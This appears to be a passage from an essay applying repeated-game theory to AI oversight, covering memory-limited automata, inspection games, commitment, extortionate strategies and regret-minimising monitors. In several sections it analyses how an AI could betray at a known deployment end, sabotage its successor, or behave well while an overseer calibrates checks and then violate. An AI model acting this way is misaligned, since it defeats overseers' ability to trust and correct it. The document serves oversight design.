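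Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, put a price on memory instead of using it as a tie-breaker, and let players choose their machines by a random draw. Their example is an employer who pays to train staff for situations they may face later, much as an overseer trains a team for incidents. As the price per state falls towards zero, lasting cooperation becomes possible again. So does every other average payoff the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them to by repeating one move every round.

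In the equilibrium that Hernández and Solan construct, the players punish each other once at the start, then make a long sequence of moves only to fill their machines' states. They settle into a routine that reuses some of those states. The random draw hides which ones, so a player trying to exploit the overlap would probably guess wrong, and a machine large enough to cover all the possibilities would lower the player's net payoff because of its size. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, players will build a machine of any size to earn slightly more. Hernández and Solan's players can't change machines during the game, but a player who could would be free to drop the punishing states after the opening.

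### Do unused safeguards really disappear?

Applying these results to oversight is an interpretation, but Rubinstein makes a similar connection when he remarks that institutions, organisations and human abilities often decay, or people discard them, if nobody uses them regularly. A safeguard that deters every violation leaves the same records as one that nobody needed, because the incident team has no incidents and the shutdown procedure never runs. An overseer looking for savings sees a cost with no visible benefit. Removing the safeguard does no harm until the AI finds out it is gone.

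This is an argument for regular drills, which put an otherwise idle safeguard to use. But a drill also costs money, and an overseer can cut it along with the safeguard. In the two-state machine, a player keeps the punishing state because the other player won't cooperate until it has seen a punishment. The closest equivalent for a drill is an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer, that withholds a licence or insurance cover until the drill is done.

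Another condition is that a drill should test the procedure without penalising the AI, so that a real sanction still makes a difference. In the nine-round example, the AI could betray just before the punishing round without any added penalty, because it was going to suffer that round anyway.

Many safeguards stay in place although they are rarely used. Ships carry lifeboats because the law requires them, though most crews never launch one in an emergency. In the model, such a law stops the overseer from switching to a one-state machine. If the overseer has to keep tit for tat, the AI's best response is a one-state machine that always cooperates. Both players then score 2 in every round, and the overseer's punishing state remains but is never used.

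One of Chen's other measures of complexity has a similar effect. It doesn't count states in which a machine punishes forever, as if someone else provided them. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium even among players who simplify without thinking ahead, because dropping the punishing state doesn't reduce its measured complexity. Tit for tat is still not an equilibrium among these players, because its punishment can end, so its punishing state counts.

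The prediction therefore applies mainly to safeguards that an overseer can drop at will while keeping the savings. A company's safety policy is more vulnerable than a law because the company can rewrite it. Even a law may preserve a safeguard only on paper. A law that requires a shutdown procedure doesn't ensure that anyone on duty knows how to carry it out, unless it also requires people to practise.

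Uncertainty about the AI gives the overseer another reason to keep a safeguard. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the overseer is certain which machine the AI uses. Suppose instead that the overseer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI always betrays, and otherwise expects it to play tit for tat. Against an AI that always betrays, tit for tat averages 0 and constant cooperation averages −1. The punishing state is therefore worth 0.001 per round, which is more than the tiny amount Rubinstein deducts for keeping it but may be less than the cost of a real safeguard. However, an AI that always betrays would reveal itself in the first round. If the AI cooperates at first, the overseer has reason to keep the safeguard only if the AI may be waiting for a better moment to betray.

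### Counting to a known end

A player may do best to betray in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. If both players know that the game has T rounds, both betray in round T. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they betray then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* showed that a limit on memory can prevent this, even if both players care only about their payoffs and lose nothing by using more memory within that limit.

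Suppose T = 1,000 and both players use tit for tat. The AI can improve on constant cooperation only by cooperating for 999 rounds and betraying in the last, which gains it one point. If it also betrays in round 999, it scores 3 in the last two rounds, compared with 4 for constant cooperation. If it betrays once in the middle, it gains 1 point but then has to accept −1 instead of 2 in the next round to restore cooperation.

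To cooperate until round 1,000 and then betray, the AI needs a separate state for each round, so it needs 1,000 states, or about 10 bits of memory. The overseer makes the same move in every round before the betrayal, so its moves don't help the AI tell the rounds apart. If the AI returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop of cooperative moves and never reach the betrayal. With only 999 states, it can't profit from knowing when the game ends. For tit for tat in a game of n rounds, the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the corresponding range as at least two states and fewer than n.

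Almost every AI has at least 10 bits of memory, so a ceiling this low matters little in practice. But Neyman's result also covers players with more than enough memory to count to T, if none of it were needed for anything else. As Neyman later stated it, for every whole number k there is an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation, provided that both machines have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states and T is large enough. For T = 1,000 and k = 3, that range runs from ten states to a billion, although the theorem doesn't establish that 1,000 rounds are enough.

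The method fills the players' memory with another task. In a simplified version, the AI's machine has a million states, plus a few for starting and punishing. In the first round, the overseer picks one of a million code words at random, and the AI must repeat it in each of the remaining 999 rounds. If the AI gets the word wrong, the overseer betrays it for the rest of the game. The AI can remember the word by using one state per word, but that uses up its memory.

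If the AI wants to betray in the last round after one particular word, it has to count rounds while repeating that word. This takes 999 states instead of one, so the AI must give up 998 other words. The overseer has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the word for which the AI can count, and the AI then gains one point. The overseer has a 998-in-a-million chance of picking a word the AI can't repeat, and the AI then loses nearly 2,000 points. On average, the AI loses about 2 points by trying to count. Neyman's players have no separate channel for code words, so they send their messages through their moves in a short opening phase and then cooperate.

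In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), Neyman extended the result to much larger machines. The number of states can grow faster than any power of T, as long as its logarithm, which measures memory in bits, becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds, T. For a million rounds, the earlier theorem with k = 3 allows about 60 bits. The later one covers, for example, memory that grows with the square root of T, which is 1,000 bits for a million rounds. Both theorems are about the limit of very long games, so these figures show how the bounds grow but don't guarantee cooperation in a million-round game.

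The number of rounds, T, limits this method. A player can convey at most one bit per round by choosing between cooperation and betrayal, so filling a memory of b bits takes at least b rounds. That hardly matters if b is 1,000 and the game lasts a million rounds, but if b is close to T, no time is left to cooperate. Neyman also shows that the usual unravelling of cooperation returns once both machines have enough states, and that the number needed grows exponentially with T. In a game of 1,000 rounds, 1,000 bits are enough to record every move of the other player, and a machine with that much memory can carry out any strategy.

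Players can cooperate even when they use different kinds of machines. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron. With suitable limits on complexity, the two can cooperate in almost all rounds in equilibrium.

### Would this stop an AI that waits for its last day?

The theorems offer an overseer little protection against an AI that knows when its deployment will end. Code words can't use up its memory, because filling a single gigabyte at one bit per round would take eight billion rounds. The AI also may not need to count rounds, since with a clock it needs only one state to cooperate through round 999 and betray in round 1,000. A date in its instructions or a timestamp in a log file would serve as a clock.

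Neyman's 1998 theorem requires only the smaller of the two machines to stay below the limit, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the AI has unlimited memory and the overseer has at most 998 states. The overseer plays tit for tat, and the AI does the same for 999 rounds and then betrays. This is an equilibrium because the overseer could gain only by betraying first, and it can't count far enough to do so at the right time. The overseer averages 1.997 per round, almost as much as under full cooperation. But that average doesn't measure the damage if the AI uses its last round to sabotage the system that replaces it.

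The theorems also show only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Constant betrayal remains one too, whatever the limits on memory.

An overseer can do more by removing the known end than by limiting the AI's ability to count. Suppose the overseer uses grim trigger and the deployment has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ending after each round. The deployment still lasts 1,000 rounds on average. However long it has run, the AI can expect another 999 rounds on average after the present one, so by betraying, it would gain 1 point now but lose 2 points in each of those rounds, or 1,998 in total. Extra memory doesn't help the AI, because there is no final round to count to. The protection ends if the overseer announces a retirement date, because the AI then knows when the game ends.

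## When does an overseer gain by committing to a fixed rule?

An overseer who is legally bound to keep tit for tat does better than one who is free to drop the punishing state, because the AI then has a reason to cooperate. Game theorists call this commitment, meaning that one player binds itself to a strategy and the other learns it before choosing its own. The player who commits is the Stackelberg leader, a term from a market model in which one firm sets its output before its rival does.

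The overseer gains nothing by committing to a rule in the two-log audit. If a fair coin decides which log to read, the overseer finds half of the steps, whether or not the rule is announced. Announcing a rule can improve the AI's behaviour only if the AI can also behave well and prefers to when the checks are strict enough.

### The speeding game

Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, give the example of a police chief who enforces the speed limit in a tourist resort. The police chief is in the overseer's position and the drivers are in the AI's. Each day, the chief chooses heavy or light inspection, and a driver chooses whether to speed. The chief's payoff comes first:

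| | Driver speeds | Driver keeps to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy inspection | 0.19, 0 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Light inspection | 0.2, 1 | 1, 0.8 |

The chief does better with light inspection than with heavy inspection, whatever the driver does. If the driver speeds, the chief gets 0.2 from light inspection and 0.19 from heavy. If the driver keeps to the limit, the chief gets 1 from light inspection and 0.7 from heavy. So without commitment the chief always inspects lightly, drivers see that they can get away with speeding, and the chief gets 0.2.

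Suppose the chief commits to inspecting heavily with probability p each day. A speeding driver gets 1 on light days and 0 on heavy ones, for an average of 1 − p. A careful driver gets 0.8 either way. Speeding has no advantage over careful driving when p is at least 0.2, because 1 − p is then at most 0.8. At p = 0.2, the chief gets an average of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

| Probability of heavy inspection | Driver's average from speeding | What the driver does | Chief's average |
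|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | speeds | 0.2 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | speeds | 0.198 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | either | 0.198 or 0.94 |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | keeps to the limit | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | keeps to the limit | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | keeps to the limit | 0.7 |

When the probability of heavy inspection is exactly 0.2, the driver has no reason to prefer one choice to the other. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. Without that assumption the chief would have no best commitment, since 0.201 would be better than 0.21, 0.2001 better still, and so on. A real chief shouldn't rely on the assumption, because an extra percentage point of heavy inspection lowers the chief's payoff by only 0.003 a day, whereas a driver who resolves the tie the other way lowers it by 0.742.

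The chief has to commit to the lottery, not to a timetable with the same frequency of heavy inspection. If heavy inspection came every fifth day and drivers knew which days, they would speed on the other four, and the chief would average 0.3.

The chief will also be tempted to cheat. When the lottery selects heavy inspection, the drivers have already decided to keep to the limit, so the chief could save 0.3 by staying at the station. But if drivers expect the chief to stay there, they will speed.

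### Announced inspections

Michael Maschler brought this idea into the theory of inspections in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue in their handbook survey, *Inspection games*, that leadership is a natural assumption there, since an inspector can announce a strategy and commit to it. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who can commit to a lottery does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment, because the leader could announce the lottery they would have used in that equilibrium. A leader who can commit only to a deterministic action has no such guarantee, and in the audit would find nothing.

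In the speeding game, commitment changes what the overseer does. Commitment can also help when the overseer's checks stay exactly the same. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an example in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods and the other side can count how many are left.

The smallest case has one inspection and two rounds. Suppose the AI wants to commit one violation, and gets 1 if it succeeds and −1 if the overseer catches it. The overseer loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from one they catch, since even a failed attempt does some harm. Suppose also that the overseer uses the inspection in round 1 with probability 1/3. If the AI violates in round 1, it averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, the overseer uses up the inspection with probability 1/3, and the AI can then violate in round 2 without being caught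 and get 1. Otherwise the overseer will inspect in round 2, so the AI behaves and gets 0. Waiting therefore also averages 1/3.

Without commitment, the overseer is willing to randomise only if the AI violates in round 1 with probability 2/3, and the overseer averages −2/3. If the overseer publicly commits to the same lottery, the AI no longer has to keep the overseer indifferent. It can wait and violate only if the inspection is gone, so the overseer averages −1/3. As before, going slightly above 1/3 removes the tie. Von Stengel finds the same pattern for any number of rounds and inspections: the side that commits uses the equilibrium schedule, and the other side acts legally while any inspections remain.

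Drivers start committing violations once the inspections run out. The police chief avoids this by drawing each day's inspection independently, so no driver can conclude that the inspections are over.

In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study checks that can raise false alarms. They assume that the inspector announces the procedure in advance, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the other side complies. Every alarm is then false, but the overseer must still act on alarms or the threat disappears. False alarms also weaken the deterrent by penalising good behaviour. If heavy inspection wrongly fined one careful driver in ten, and a fine cost 1, a careful driver would average 0.8 − 0.1p, where p is the probability of heavy inspection. The chief would then have to inspect heavily at least 22 percent of the time instead of 20.

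If a 20 percent chance of a thorough inspection is enough to deter each AI, an overseer who can do only one inspection per round can deter five AIs by picking one at random each time. This doesn't work even for two AIs if each needs more than a 50 percent chance. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, work out the best strategy for a committed overseer who can inspect at most one of two agents per period and wants to minimise violations, giving more weight to early ones.

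### The tyranny of the weak

Simplicity can also commit an overseer to a rule. An overseer whose rule is a small automaton can't revise it during play, so an AI with unlimited memory has to adapt to the overseer. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) covers this case.

Their theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game between an unlimited player and one who can use only connected finite automata, against which, as described earlier, the other player can undo every mistake. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that earns at least as much as any other against every such automaton. Roughly, the player experiments until it has identified the automaton, then plays the best response to it.

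A dominant strategy can hurt the stronger player because it makes that player's reaction completely predictable. The weaker player can choose a machine knowing that the stronger one will end up playing the best response to it, and can therefore "blackmail" the stronger player, as Gilboa and Samet put it.

Consider the game from the previous section, in which the AI works carefully or cuts corners and the overseer grants or withholds resources. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for cooperation, 0 each for mutual betrayal, and 3 against −1 when only one player betrays. The overseer uses this machine:

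| State | Overseer's move | Next state if the AI works carefully | Next state if the AI cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | withhold | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | grant | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | withhold | 1 | 3 |

An AI that always works carefully alternates between scores of −1 and 2, which average 0.5. If it cuts corners whenever it has the resources, it scores −1, 3 and −1 over three rounds, which average 1/3. If it always cuts corners, it gets 0. Its best response is therefore to work carefully in every round, even though it goes without resources in half of them. The overseer averages 2.5, more than it would under full cooperation, using a rule with three states against an AI with unlimited memory.

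The blackmail works only if the AI would rather give in than be punished. In a zero-sum game it has nothing to gain by giving in, and Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can then push any finite automaton, connected or not, down to its maxmin level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The theorem also doesn't account for how long the identification takes. Fortnow and Whang point out that in the general strategy, both the number of rounds and the computing time per round grow exponentially with the size of the overseer's machine. This growth is manageable with three states, but an AI facing a large and unfamiliar machine may never find the best response the overseer was counting on.

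The overseer's power comes from moving first, not from being weak. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) shows that a leader with more memory than the follower can work out the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it. If the AI commits to a demand and the overseer adapts, the AI has the first mover's power, and its larger memory helps it.

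### The best machine to commit to

Zuo and Tang also give a linear program that finds the leader's best machine. The resources game shows why a linear program can be enough. The overseer chooses the share of rounds in which each pair of moves should occur, then builds a machine that goes through the pairs in a fixed cycle and withholds resources if the AI departs from it. The AI goes along if its average payoff from the cycle is at least 0, which is what it gets when punished. Each player's average is a sum of the game's payoffs weighted by those shares, so the overseer's objective and the AI's condition for going along are both linear in the shares.

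Suppose the AI always works carefully and the overseer withholds resources in a share x of rounds. The overseer averages 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, and the AI averages −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x. The overseer does best with the largest x that keeps the AI's average at 0 or above, which is x = 2/3. The overseer then averages 8/3, or about 2.67, and the AI is again exactly indifferent. With x = 1/2, the three-state machine above gives the overseer a slightly lower payoff but the AI a more reliable incentive.

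The same method achieves less in the speeding game. Suppose the chief inspects lightly until a driver speeds, then heavily for a month. The driver gets 1 on the day of the offence and 0.8 on each later day by keeping to the limit, so he gains by speeding once a month. As with the probation rule earlier, he gains from the first offence however long the heavy inspection lasts, because it doesn't hurt a careful driver. The chief needs the lottery, or a penalty that a driver can't escape by behaving well afterwards.

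### Extortion with one round of memory

Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies show that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs. In the resources game, suppose the overseer grants resources with probability 0.6 after a round of careful work, and never after a round in which the AI cut corners. If the AI works carefully in a share y of rounds, in whatever pattern, the overseer grants resources in a share 0.6y of rounds.

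In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. If the AI works carefully a fraction y of the time, the overseer cooperates a fraction 0.6y of the time. The AI therefore averages 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y, and the overseer averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y. The overseer gets three times as much as the AI whatever the AI does, and the AI maximises its payoff by always working carefully. A longer memory doesn't help the AI, because its payoff depends only on y. The AI doesn't need to randomise either, because a deterministic best response always exists in infinitely repeated two-player games, as *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) shows. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) covers simple rules of this type in repeated games generally.

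If the overseer grants resources with probability q after careful work, the AI earns 3q − 1 per round by always working carefully, and the overseer earns 3 − q. As q falls towards 1/3, the overseer's payoff approaches 8/3, the same limit as in the linear program, and the AI's incentive to work carefully disappears. At q = 1 the rule is tit for tat, and the AI earns 2 per round by working carefully. At q = 0.35 it earns 0.05, and would stop if careful work cost it 1.1 instead of 1. Few overseers have reason to set q that low, because they usually want careful work from an AI rather than the largest share of the payoff.

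### What if the overseer doesn't know the AI's payoffs?

Blocki and colleagues raise this objection to their own example. The chief can't calculate the 0.2 without knowing how much drivers value speeding. The objection applies even more to an AI, whose goals may be unclear to the people who trained it.

An overseer can partly make up for ignorance by inspecting more than seems necessary. If the chief believes only that the required probability of heavy inspection is between 0.1 and 0.4, inspecting heavily with probability 0.4 secures a payoff of 0.88. If the chief thinks every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best commitment is to inspect heavily every day, which brings 0.7 instead of 0.2. This depends on the chief having the resources for heavy inspection, and on daily heavy inspection being enough to deter.

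Some rules also require less knowledge. In von Stengel's game, the inspector's schedule doesn't depend on how much a violation is worth or how many violations the other side is planning. The inspector only needs to know the size of the penalty relative to the gain. The schedule also works if the inspector never learns about violations in uninspected periods.

An overseer might be able to learn the AI's payoffs from its behaviour. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* studies leaders who start without this knowledge and gain it through repeated interaction. A leader can easily learn from a follower who responds to each rule as it comes, but a far-sighted follower can mislead the leader. Suppose the chief tries a heavy-inspection rate of 10 percent for thirty days. A driver who considers only the present will speed, because speeding earns 0.9 points a day on average and keeping to the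 limit earns 0.8. A far-sighted driver keeps to the limit and gives up 3 points in total. If the chief concludes that 10 percent is enough and commits to it for a year, the driver then speeds and gains 36.5 points compared with keeping to the limit.

Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, prove that this problem can be unavoidable. In their model, two equally far-sighted players choose learning algorithms for a repeated game that only one of them fully knows. For some games, no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its commitment payoff. Either that player never learns enough about the game, or it does but can't use the knowledge, because if it did, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that prevents the learning. An overseer should therefore be slow to relax the checks just because an AI behaved well while the overseer was deciding how strict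 to be.

### Why would the AI believe the announcement?

Each time the lottery selects heavy inspection, the chief can save 0.3 by ignoring it. If drivers found out and stopped believing the announcement, the chief's average would fall from 0.94 to 0.2, canceling the saving in less than half a day. So the chief has good reason to keep the promise if drivers can tell when it is broken.

If the lottery is private, drivers can't tell right away whether the chief is following the rule. Even under an honest chief, any given ten days will all be light about 11 percent of the time. Drivers who keep count will eventually notice a large shortfall. Over 400 days, an honest chief inspects heavily about 80 times, give or take 8, so a chief who does so only 40 times is almost certainly cheating. Telling a rate of 19 percent from one of 20 would take many thousands of days, and that small difference is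 enough to make speeding profitable.

The overseer can do better by making the lottery verifiable with the published fingerprint of a secret seed, as described earlier. The overseer can also run the lottery on software that staff can't override. An AI that reads this program learns that the threat is real, so here the overseer wants the AI to know the rule and needs to keep only the seed secret.

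### AIs that don't respond

Deterrence has no effect on an AI that ignores the consequences of its actions or doesn't know about them. The second problem Blocki and colleagues see in their example is that tourists may not know how strictly the police enforce the limit and may leave before they can find out.

An overseer can gain by committing to a rule even if some AIs don't respond to it. Suppose some drivers always keep to the limit, and the rest speed unless the chief deters them. By committing, the chief loses 0.06 on each driver who always keeps to the limit, since inspecting them achieves nothing, and gains 0.74 on each driver who can be deterred. The chief gains overall if more than 7.5 percent of drivers can be deterred. Drivers who speed whatever happens hardly affect the calculation, because the chief gets about 0.2 from them with or without the commitment.

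An AI can also arrive at this response through training, without calculating it, if training rewards violations that succeed and penalises those that inspectors catch. At an inspection rate of exactly 20 percent, the rewards and penalties would cancel out on average, so training would push the AI towards neither speeding nor complying. At 30 percent, speeding is worse than complying by an average of 0.1 per round.

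Blackmail depends much more on how the AI responds. If the overseer uses the three-state machine against an AI that plays tit for tat, the AI works carefully in round 1, gets no resources, and cuts corners in round 2. From round 4 on, the overseer withholds resources and the AI cuts corners forever, so both average 0. If the overseer had also played tit for tat, it would have averaged 2. Press and Dyson compare extortion, when both players understand it, to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and, if the other refuses, both get nothing. If the AI is known to refuse bad offers, the overseer may make better ones.

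### When one violation is worth more than any penalty

Let G be what the AI gains from a successful violation and L what it loses if the overseer catches it, both compared with behaving well. Violating is unprofitable if (1 − p)G is no more than pL, so the overseer has to inspect with probability

p ≥ G/(G + L)

In the speeding game, G is 0.2 and L is 0.8, so p is 0.2. A larger penalty lowers the inspection rate needed. If the gap between a speeder's payoffs when unnoticed and when caught were twice as large, p = 0.1 would be enough and the chief would get 0.97. Blocki and colleagues note that letting the overseer choose the punishment too makes the best commitment harder to compute, because the inspection rate and the punishment are multiplied together.

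The penalty L has an upper limit, because an overseer can't take more from an AI than the AI expects to gain from future rounds. If the gain from a violation, G, is a hundred times as large as L, the required probability of inspection is 99 percent. In von Stengel's example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, the theft that completes a bomb brings the largest reward. The inspection schedule can ignore the size of the reward only because von Stengel assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to it. With a capped penalty, the overseer has to inspect more as the stakes rise, and for the most dangerous actions it has to check every time and block the action until the check is complete.

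The overseer gains a lot if the AI can't carry out such a violation in a single step. Suppose it takes ten steps, the overseer inspects each one independently with probability p, and a catch at any step ends the attempt. The AI then succeeds with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. With G still a hundred times L, the overseer needs to inspect only 37 percent of the steps to make the attempt unprofitable from the start. This assumes that an inspector who sees a single step can recognise it as part of a violation.

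## When does an overseer gain by learning from what the AI does?

An overseer who commits to a rule needs some idea of what the AI wants, because the rule has to make violations unprofitable. Without this knowledge, the overseer can start with a rough rule and change the checks as results come in. Most algorithms for doing this aim to keep down external regret, a measure that James Hannan introduced in 1957. It compares the overseer's total payoff with what the best single choice, repeated in every round, would have earned:

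regret = maxᵢ Σₜ h(i, jₜ) − Σₜ h(iₜ, jₜ)

Here iₜ and jₜ are the overseer's and the AI's moves in round t, h is the overseer's payoff, and i ranges over the overseer's options. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero (or below) as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. The formula calculates what the overseer would have earned by playing differently, but it keeps the AI's moves jₜ unchanged.

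### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The overseer gives each option a weight, raises the weight whenever the option would have paid off, and picks an option at random in proportion to the weights. If Sᵢ is the total that option i would have earned so far, the overseer picks it with probability

p(i) = exp(ηSᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ηSₖ)

where the learning rate η determines how strongly the overseer reacts to each result. In the two-log audit, setting η to ln 2 makes a log's weight double each time the AI hides a step there:

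| Round | Weights of A and B | Chance of reading A | Where the AI hides the step | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | A | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | A | 0.67 |

On average, the overseer finds 2.03 of these four steps. It would have found three by reading log A every time, so its expected regret is 0.97.

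In a long game, the overseer should learn much more slowly, because large swings in the weights make the next reading easy to predict. With N options, payoffs between 0 and 1 and the best choice of the learning rate η, the expected regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2). For 10,000 rounds of the audit, the overseer should raise a weight by about 2.4 percent at a time, which keeps the expected regret to at most 59.

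One of the two logs must contain at least half of the steps, so an overseer who always read that log would have found at least 5,000. The learning overseer therefore finds at least 4,941 on average, or 49.4 percent, even if the AI knows the algorithm and has unlimited memory. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves more generally that in any zero-sum game, a no-regret learner's long-run average payoff is at least the value of the game.

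An overseer that chooses which log to check by flipping a fair coin finds 5,000 hidden steps on average, whatever the AI does. An overseer that learns from the AI's behavior may average up to 59 fewer, but it can find more if the AI is careless. If the AI hides 70 percent of its steps in log A, the learning overseer finds at least 6,941 on average, while the coin-flipping overseer still finds 5,000.

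The guarantee also depends on fresh randomness. The earlier overseer who keeps a running tally and always reads the log the AI has used more often also learns, but does so deterministically. An AI that keeps the same tally knows which log will stay closed and hides every step there. Over 10,000 rounds, this overseer finds nothing and has a regret of 5,000.

### The drift to light inspection

In the speeding game, which isn't zero-sum, the same algorithm leads the police chief to the worst outcome. Drivers keep to the limit only if the probability of heavy inspection is at least 20 percent, but on any one day light inspection is better for the chief.

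Suppose the chief starts with equal weights and a learning rate of 0.1, and drivers respond to the current probability of heavy inspection. At first they are careful, so light inspection earns 0.3 more than heavy inspection each day. The chief's expected payoff rises from 0.85 on day 1 to 0.94 on day 47. On day 48, the probability of heavy inspection falls below 20 percent, drivers start to speed, and the chief's payoff drops to 0.2. The algorithm doesn't return to heavy inspection, because light inspection still earns slightly more each day. Blocki and colleagues point out that any algorithm that minimises external regret must end up inspecting lightly.

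The chief is doing well by this measure, because always inspecting lightly would have earned hardly any more, given that the drivers sped. A chief who sticks to heavy inspection 21 percent of the time averages 0.937 but has a regret of 0.063 per day, because always inspecting lightly would have earned 1 if the drivers had stayed careful anyway.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used for the resources game, two players who use tit for tat earn 2 each per round. Each has a regret of 1 per round, because betrayal would have earned 3 if the other player had kept cooperating. Two no-regret learners avoid this regret by ending up betraying each other, and they earn 0.

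### Counting the AI's reaction

Blocki and colleagues propose a measure that takes reactions into account. They study bounded-memory games, in which a round's payoff can depend on the last m rounds as well as on the current moves. For example, a hospital may lose more from a privacy violation if there have been others recently. In their model, the hospital or police chief stays in place while the people under inspection come and go. A k-adaptive adversary reacts to everything it has seen since it arrived, but about every k rounds it forgets everything, as if one tourist had left and another had arrived.

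The k-adaptive regret is the highest average payoff that any inspection policy in some comparison set would earn in a hypothetical replay of the game, minus the average payoff of the chief's algorithm. The replay is divided into windows of about k rounds. Within each window, the adversary reacts to the replayed policy as the real one would have. At the start of each window, the history returns to what actually happened. When k = 0, the adversary does not react to the replayed policy, and the measure is external regret.

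Blocki and colleagues illustrate the idea with tourists who stay for seven days. A cautious tourist keeps to the speed limit on the first day, while a bold one speeds. After that, both speed unless they have seen heavy inspection. The table gives the chief's total payoff per visit.

| Chief's plan | Cautious visitor | Bold visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Light inspection every day | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Heavy inspection every day | 4.9 | 4.39 |
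| Heavy inspection on the first day only | 6.7 | 6.19 |

Under external regret, the heavy first day counts as a mistake that lowers the chief's payoff by 0.3 when the visitor is cautious. In the replay, however, the visitor speeds for six days without it, which lowers the chief's payoff by 4.8. An algorithm that minimises k-adaptive regret therefore learns to inspect on the first day, without knowing the drivers' payoffs. But the plan works only because these visitors don't know the timetable and take one heavy day as a sign of strict enforcement.

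The algorithm divides the game into blocks of about T^(1/4) rounds, picks one policy for each block, and updates the weights only when the block is over. This gives the adversary time to react, so a policy's score includes the reaction. The average regret is at most

(m + 4√(N ln N)) / T^(1/4)

where N is the number of policies in the comparison set. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Suppose the chief compares only eight plans, with heavy inspection on one particular day of the visit or not at all, and m is 7. Then the bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until about three billion days have passed, or eight million years. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

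The comparison set can also be far larger. A policy that reacts to the last seven days of inspections specifies a move for each of 128 possible histories, so there are 2¹²⁸ such policies. Blocki and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can compete with all policies of this kind in every bounded-memory game, unless NP = RP. That would mean randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe. The result holds for k of 1 or more if the overseer sees the other player's moves, and even for k = 0 if it doesn't.

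The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Each state of the game stands for a variable in a long list of conditions, the overseer's move in that state makes the variable true or false, and the payoff depends on how many conditions are met. Doing nearly as well as the best policy requires finding a nearly best solution to the puzzle, which is known to be hard. For k = 0, there are efficient algorithms that come within a fixed margin of the best policy. Blocki and colleagues left open whether they exist for larger k.

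### An AI that never forgets

No algorithm, however slow, can keep regret low against every adversary that remembers the whole game. Blocki and colleagues show this with a game of the following form. In any round, the overseer can make a concession that lowers its own payoff. The AI may have secretly picked one round, and it will cooperate forever if the overseer concedes in that round. An overseer who stops conceding may miss that round and lose the chance of cooperation for good. But if the AI never picked a round, an overseer who keeps conceding lowers its payoff forever and gains nothing. Any overseer will therefore have high regret in at least one of these cases.

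Limiting the AI's memory to the last m rounds doesn't remove the problem, because the AI can store older information in its own moves and repeat it before forgetting it. The k-adaptive model rules this out by erasing the AI's whole memory at once. It fits an AI that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, provided the AI can't leave itself notes.

Liu and colleagues study opponents who are never reset. They calculate repeated policy regret by replaying the whole game and letting the opponents react to everything that would have happened. By this measure, tit for tat does well against itself, because a player can gain only one point by betraying in the last round.

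Liu and colleagues also prove that average regret can't fall to zero in general unless the opponent's memory is imperfect. In one of their examples, the opponent either copies or reverses the learner's first move in round 2, depending on its own opening move, and then repeats its round 2 move forever. The learner has to choose its first move without knowing which kind of opponent it faces, and it can't undo the effect of a wrong choice. This opponent needs to remember only one round, since it can determine its next move from its last one.

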